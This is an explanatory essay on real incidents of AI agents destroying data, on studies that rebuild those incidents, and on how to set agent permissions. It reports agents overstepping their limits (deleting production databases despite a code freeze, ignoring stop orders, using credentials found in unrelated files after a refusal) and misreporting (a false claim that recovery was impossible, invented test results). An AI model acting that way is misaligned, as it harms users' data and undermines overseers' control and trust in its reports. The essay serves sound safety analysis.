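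*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including one of a similar loss. An agent copied documents from iCloud, Apple's online storage, and then removed the originals. The copies were empty placeholders, so the user lost 110 legal documents. Checking the size of the copies would have revealed the problem, but counting them would not have.

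### A deleted database and wrong advice about recovery

Also in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which bars any changes to the system, and had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live application's database. Fortune (2025) reported that it contained data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

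Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved version. The agent told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

The agent wrongly reported that a recoverable loss was permanent, the opposite of falsely reporting success. A user who believed it might have given up on the data, or kept working and made recovery harder. The agent could have checked the guide or looked for saved versions before answering.

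It is less clear what the agent believed when it deleted the data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traces the reported cause to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. With that setup, an agent could easily mistake a command for a harmless part of testing. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Lemkin had forbidden all changes.

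### An instruction to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems follow human intentions, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began clearing out old messages without asking.

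Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which the agent's program condenses a long history, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent would then still have had the task of cleaning up the inbox, but not the requirement to get permission. The test inbox could not have exposed this problem because the agent's history there never grew long enough to be condensed.

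Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent four messages from her phone, first asking what the agent was doing and then ordering it to stop, but it carried on. Compaction is a poor explanation for this, because these were the newest messages in the conversation. The program may have held the messages until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut it down there.

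Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted a huge chunk of the inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Neither gives the number of emails involved. A note in one of the agent's commands mentions moving messages to the trash, and many email services keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to restore them.

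### Two databases deleted through a hosting service

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises the February 2026 accident at DataTalks.Club. A coding agent was moving the site's infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. The file was out of date, and when the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, it deleted the production database and its automatic backups.

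No one had compared the file with what was actually running. Amazon, which hosted the database, restored the data a day later from a copy its support staff could reach. The site's owner, Grigorev, later told Fortune (2026) about his own mistakes.

The PocketOS accident happened on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

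To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but it also allowed deletions across the account. The agent sent one request, and the deletion took nine seconds. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. The volume held the production database, which the agent would probably have discovered if it had looked up where the volume was in use.

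The volume's backups seemed to have gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping rental companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers were arriving to collect cars. But Railway also had copies stored elsewhere. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back. Crane wrote his long post before the recovery, so anyone who read only that would think three months of bookings had gone for good.

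Crane says that every Railway token carried full authority, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Someone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's deletion was a request from a program, which took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests.

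Kaya and colleagues point out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data was recovered from a copy that the agent couldn't reach. Gupta apparently had no such copy.

### Wrong about the state, or past a known limit

Some agents cause damage because they are wrong about the state of the software, while others go past a limit they know about. Correct information should stop the first kind of agent, but not necessarily the second.

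In the PocketOS case, the agent was, by its own account, wrong about which data the volume held. But it also searched for a credential that nobody had given it for this task, which the mistake about the volume doesn't explain. In the Replit case, the agent may have misunderstood which database it was using, but it also had clear instructions to change nothing.

Kaya and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in an experiment with six small open models and nine database systems. They gave agents ordinary jobs with hidden hazards, such as clearing test data stored near production data.

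One of the systems was Valkey, where every new connection starts in database 0, and the researchers had put the production data there. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with a permanent loss, the agent meant to empty staging but emptied production, because it sent a command that empties whichever database the connection is in. Like a toggle press, this command's effect depends on the current state. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that their database layout made the mistake more likely.

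The researchers had also planted the credential of an account with unrestricted access in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts read and used this credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. Qwen3.5-9B saw the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Switching to a stronger account after a refusal is more than a simple misreading of the database's state.

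Some losses fit neither description, because the agent did what the user literally asked. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss under default settings, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table. In one of the tasks that led to these losses, the user told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on the list.

Zhong and colleagues found 28 real reports in which the agent lost a safety instruction after compaction or during a long session, as Yue says hers did. In 38 reports, the agent broke a safety instruction that was still available to it.

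### Rebuilding the accidents

A report may say what caused an accident, but it can't show whether the accident would have happened without that cause. Wang and colleagues test this with ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds each incident offline in two versions. One version contains the hazard that the report blames, and the other is identical except that it lacks the hazard. Researchers run the same model many times in both and compare:

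effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

For the Replit case, the agent must fix a bug in a demonstration application during a code freeze. In the hazardous version, the application's tests use the production database, so running them wipes it, while in the other version they use a temporary database. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 runs without it.

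This makes the reported cause plausible, since running tests is a normal part of fixing a bug. It doesn't prove that Replit's agent did the same, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs.

The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Weaker models therefore only partly explain the older accidents.

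Of the 72 original incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, an agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing what its task required.

One replication by Wang and colleagues recreates an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered official Australian health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. Australia's government began an inquiry into the incident in September 2026. In the replication, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and never did so in 30 runs without the hazard. The count of entries doesn't show whether the agents failed to realise that the area was off limits or realised and entered anyway.

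A further experiment suggests that most of the harm came from failing to foresee consequences. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and what it would lead to, for example that the tests would delete the production database. This cut harm to 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it for the other four models. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left it at 83% to 98%. (These figures must come from situations where harm was already common, because the overall rates were much lower.)

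The models still caused most of the harm when they were reminded of the user's rule or told the fact without its consequence. They seem to have had trouble inferring from "the tests use the production database" that running the tests would destroy it. OS-Atlas had a similar difficulty in the toggle benchmark, where telling it a switch's true position barely changed what it did.

Every replication contains a hazard that had already led an agent to cause harm at least once, so the 18% to 33% range is not an accident rate for everyday use. The team also diagnosed and repaired failed replications, which would tend to raise the number that reproduced the harm.

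### Reports without a denominator

The number of public reports depends on three things:

reports = runs × share of runs with an accident × share of accidents that somebody reports

Nobody outside the companies knows any of the three numbers on the right. If reports double in a year, agents may have become less reliable, or twice as many people may be using them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects 695 agent incidents from two public repositories that link to media reports. The collection is useful for finding kinds of failure, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because there is no matching count of runs that went well.

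People are also more likely to report serious damage. Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user could undo the damage in 180 reports, and 40% of those involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. If users were five times as likely to report such a loss as one they could fully repair, the true share among all accidents would be about 12%.

Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but damage that users never notice can't be reported. In 68% of the 152 cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

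Many reports contain errors. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available, they confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76 and could not confirm 7. The sources contradicted the other two. One came from a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Most corrections were to smaller errors, such as a wrong number or date. In the PocketOS case, 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but they are separate companies.

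Some reports describe demonstrations of what could go wrong rather than accidents, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates these from harm that someone suffered. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there is no record of harm to a customer. A total that counts this alongside Lemkin's deleted database mixes demonstrations with actual harm.

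### Explanations after the fact

Crane calls the PocketOS agent's explanation a confession and treats it as evidence of why the agent acted. A log of the agent's actions could confirm or refute its statement that it had not read Railway's documentation. Its claim to have guessed that only staging would be affected is much harder to test, because a model can write a plausible explanation of an action afterwards, whatever caused it.

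Such statements can be wrong, as when the Replit agent confidently described a working rollback as impossible. Zhong and colleagues say that the agent "actively lies" in 11% of the cases with a known reaction, and they count invented test results and false claims to have fixed bugs as lies. However, a user's report seldom shows whether the model had recognised that its statements were false.

Kaya and colleagues found that agents left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials that caused it, mostly because the agents ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports that the agents did write missed or denied the damaging change. Larger models may report more reliably.

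### Why so few accidents on screens

Commands typed into a shell, the text interface to an operating system, account for 65% of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' collection, partly because most of the agents they studied were coding tools. Shell damage may also be easier to notice and document. A command can delete a whole folder, and it leaves a line of text that the user can publish, while a wrong click on a settings page may change one value and leave no record that the user would think to check. When Claude stopped a screen recording in 2024, the incident became public only because Anthropic chose to mention it.

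## Deciding what an agent may change on its own

A company that gives an agent access to its software has to decide which changes the agent may make without asking. An average success rate is a poor guide because it counts every failure equally. Two agents that each complete 95% of their tasks get the same score, even if one fails by leaving a screen too bright and the other by making the payroll folder public.

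### The expected loss from one action

It matters more how often an action goes wrong, whether anybody notices, and how much the repair costs. Multiplying these gives a rough expected loss:

expected loss = chance of an error × chance that nobody notices × cost of repair

The figures in this table are invented, but the contrast between the actions is realistic.

| Action | Chance of an error | Chance that nobody notices | Cost of repair | Expected loss |
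|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on dark mode | 5% | 5% | $1 | $0.0025 |
| Pay a supplier $2,000 | 0.5% | 20% | $2,000 | $2 |
| Restrict access to customer records | 0.5% | 80% | $50,000 | $200 |

The agent gets the access setting wrong a tenth as often as dark mode, but the expected loss is 80,000 times as large. Most of the difference arises because access errors are harder to repair. They are also harder to notice, since a folder that is open to strangers looks much the same to its owner as a private one, while anyone using the screen can see whether it is dark.

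The formula assumes that an error causes no loss if somebody notices it. That is about right for dark mode, but if the bank can't recall a payment, noticing the error doesn't recover the money. The middle factor then no longer applies, and the expected loss on the payment rises from $2 to $10.

### How errors multiply over a long task

Most tasks take many steps. If every step has to be right, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ.

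| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Accuracy per step needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 99.65% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.89% |
| 318 | 4% | 99.97% |

An accuracy of 99.97% allows about one error in 3,000 steps.

Real agents' errors are not independent. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, so one wrong step need not ruin the task, and in those cases the table overstates the risk of failure. But one mistake can also make the next more likely, as happened when models kept a running total, so an accuracy of 99% on short tasks may not hold on long ones.

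Errors also cluster by task. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes about half of its 318-step tasks, compared with 4% if errors were spread evenly. Repeating a failed task would hardly ever help, because all of the failures are on the hard half.

There is good evidence of this clustering. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its test tasks several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs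 had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets.

### What time horizons leave open

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. At 80% success, the horizon was a little over three hours, according to the publication Every.

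Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for gaps of this kind. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, then

success rate = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

where the half-life is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon shrinks to about a third of its length at 80% success, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

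If Mythos Preview had a half-life of 16 hours, its 80% horizon would be about five hours, not three. The difference could be measurement error. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon, and the low end of that range would imply an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

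Ord has since revised the model. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) persuaded him that agents' failure rates fall during a task. Tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon would then fail more often than the half-life model predicts, which is a problem for setting permissions because many of the actions that need permission are short. Zhao shows that the decline may be an illusion, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising.

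The horizon at 99% success is especially uncertain. Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A company therefore can't use a time horizon to decide whether to let an agent change a setting. Pressing a switch takes a person perhaps two seconds, so a half-life of 16 hours would imply about one failure in 40,000 tries, but nobody has measured a failure rate like that. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Hamilton argues that METR's own curve hides a minimum rate of random errors on easy tasks.

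### Measuring consistency and predictability

An agent that fails on the same tasks every time is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because its owner can keep those tasks away from it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency and several other properties that a success rate doesn't capture. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks in which the agent could change bookings and issue refunds.

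To measure consistency, the team ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the runs of a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores 0.04, although its success rate is also 60%.

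Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers for calibration, which is whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time, and for discrimination, which is whether it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low for all models |
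| Same actions in the same order | Agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Coping with tool failures | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Varied widely between models |
| Calibration | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on customer service, little changed or worse on research |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

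For setting permissions, discrimination (whether an agent is less confident on the tasks it fails) matters more than calibration. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. If its confidence dropped before a bad payment, a program could hold that payment for review. The agents in this study reported their confidence after the task, which would be too late to stop a payment.

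An agent that always fails still gets a perfect score for consistency, and one that misreads a settings page the same way every time could break the same setting for 1,000 accounts.

The paper's safety score multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the severity of the violation, much like the expected-loss formula. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. Repair costs in the table of expected losses differ by a factor of 50,000, so a company would have to replace the severity values with its own costs. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delegate payments.

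The study used one agent program for each test, and a language model judged the violations. Neither test focused mainly on operating switches and forms, so the results may not apply to those tasks.

### Safer commands and read-only access

One way to reduce the chance of an error is to give the agent set-to-state commands, which it can safely repeat, instead of switches to press. The argument for this rests mostly on the fact that pressing a toggle twice undoes the change. StateAct did better working through code than through the screen, but code does far more than set switches. Giving the same agent the same switches with each kind of control would test the difference more directly. Set-to-state commands also don't prevent an agent from picking the wrong account or value.

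A company can also start an agent with read-only access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has worked partly this way. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that the agent could generally read files without interruption but might ask before modifying or moving them.

An agent with read-only access to a system can't press the wrong switch in it, but can still do much of the work. For example, it could list every account with the wrong security setting and leave an ordinary program to make the changes. Read access still carries risks, because the agent may see private data or passwords. In the database experiment described earlier, some agents found the credential of a more powerful account and used it.

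### Whether people read what they approve

The obvious safeguard for a risky action is to ask a person first. Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The constant requests also led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

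Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

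Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their review would have stopped few more.

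The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could also reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly may see more prompts. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison to decide whether to make auto mode the default. Even so, the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so real users could do much better and still miss most dangerous commands.

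Anthropic also reports on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Frequent permission prompts also encourage people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

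People do say no when a question is worth their attention. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex. An agent that asked once, before the payment run, with the names and amounts on one screen, would probably get a more careful answer than one that asked at every click. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* divides his attention this way, using auto mode for his own code but reviewing each action himself when the work affects other teams.

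### Undo, staged changes and a separate check

Other protections make an error easier to notice or repair. An agent can stage a change, which lets a person or program inspect it before it takes effect. Undo works afterwards, but only if the software still has the old value. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a form of undo, because the data remains until the delay ends.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that combines several of these ideas. TaskVM shows the user a table of the facts that matter to a task. For each fact, the table can show the value the user wants, the value currently on the screen, and whether the agent must leave it alone. When postponing a meeting, for example, the user can ask for a new date in the calendar and mark a flight booking as protected. Changing the wanted value doesn't change the table's record of the on-screen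 value, which updates only after the system checks the application again.

TaskVM sorts actions by how far it can take them back:

- Reversible actions leave no trace when undone, such as ticking a box on a form that the user hasn't submitted.
- Compensatable actions have an outside effect that a second action can offset, such as a mistaken message followed by a correction.
- Irreversible actions can't be taken back, such as a completed payment. The system marks these before a rollback, so the user doesn't expect it to recover them.

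A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots before TaskVM accepts a task as done. On 36 test tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, a standard agent in 18, and an agent that wrote a plan first in 17. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the standard agent. TaskVM restored the original state in four of the six trials that tested this. The other two agents had no command for restoring it and never did so in their eight trials.

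TaskVM's verifier requires evidence that the agent made the change, which is meant to stop agents from claiming credit for work they haven't done, but this can cause errors with toggles. If a user asks the agent to turn on an alarm that is already on, the agent should change nothing, but a strict verifier would reject that response. The agent might then press the switch to produce a change, which would turn the alarm off. The verifier should accept a state that was already correct, as long as a fresh screenshot confirms it.

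In a user study, 37 people supervised an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. The agent's steps were prerecorded, so it behaved the same way in both. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat, and their control over recovery at 5.56 and 4.63. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback, and two asked for a rollback in chat.

But their interventions were no more successful. With each interface, 18 of the 35 scored interventions had succeeded by the end of the task. More trust without better results could be dangerous, because people who trust an agent more may check it less.

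The equal scores are also hard to interpret. No participant succeeded with both interfaces, although we would expect about nine to do so if the two results were unrelated. Success most likely depended on which tasks people received. If so, the study can't show whether TaskVM helps. Yang and colleagues use the equal scores only to check that neither interface had easier tasks.

Participants were also overconfident about what the agent had done. With chat, their confidence averaged 70.8%, but they answered all the questions correctly only 45.0% of the time. With TaskVM, the figures were 70.4% and 57.1%. These percentages come from about 20 sets of answers for each interface, so the improvement is uncertain.

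### Measured reliability or tolerable errors

One position is that an agent should get authority over a class of action only after tests show that it performs that class reliably. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work, much as aviation systems need certification. They would hold agents that act alone to a higher standard. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unfit to run unattended.

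Testing each class of action separately makes sense because errors cluster, so an agent that is reliable with calendars may not be reliable with refunds. But confirming a low error rate takes many tests. If an agent makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 actions therefore takes about 3,000 tests without an error, and these may have to be repeated when the model changes or a settings page is redesigned.

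For the most expensive actions, relying on testing alone is impractical. To cut the expected loss on the access setting from $200 to $1 through accuracy alone, the agent could make only one error in 40,000 actions, and confirming that rate would take about 120,000 tests without an error. Having a program check for public folders every few minutes would be far easier. If the program cut the chance that nobody notices an error from 80% to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $2.50 without any improvement in the agent.

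General reliability could also be years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, which would still mean failing one task in five.

The other position is to accept errors that do little harm, can be reversed and are no more common than human ones. Few people would want an agent to pass 3,000 tests before it may turn on dark mode. The case is strongest where someone can easily check the result before it takes effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will have 50% horizons of years or even decades on such software tasks, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. If a test suite can reject bad attempts, an agent that often fails can still be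 useful.

Anthropic's case for auto mode rests partly on its finding that the mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This is a low standard, because the testers refused few of the dangerous commands. People may be much more careful when they do the work themselves than when they approve someone else's. An agent can also repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone notices, so it could do more damage than a person with the same error rate. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

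The two positions are closer than they look, because nobody can know that an agent's errors do little harm, or are no worse than human ones, without measuring them. They differ mainly over what to do before those measurements exist. Under the expected-loss formula, the agent would be allowed to act where an error is easy to repair and somebody would notice it, but not elsewhere.

Both positions also depend on sorting actions correctly, and the right class for a command can change. A command that resets a programmer's files is harmless if all the work is saved and destructive if it isn't, so Anthropic now shows its classifier whether there is unsaved work before such a command runs. The agent's own judgement is a weak basis for the sorting. By its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only test data. An access token without permission to delete storage volumes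 would have prevented the deletion regardless of that guess.
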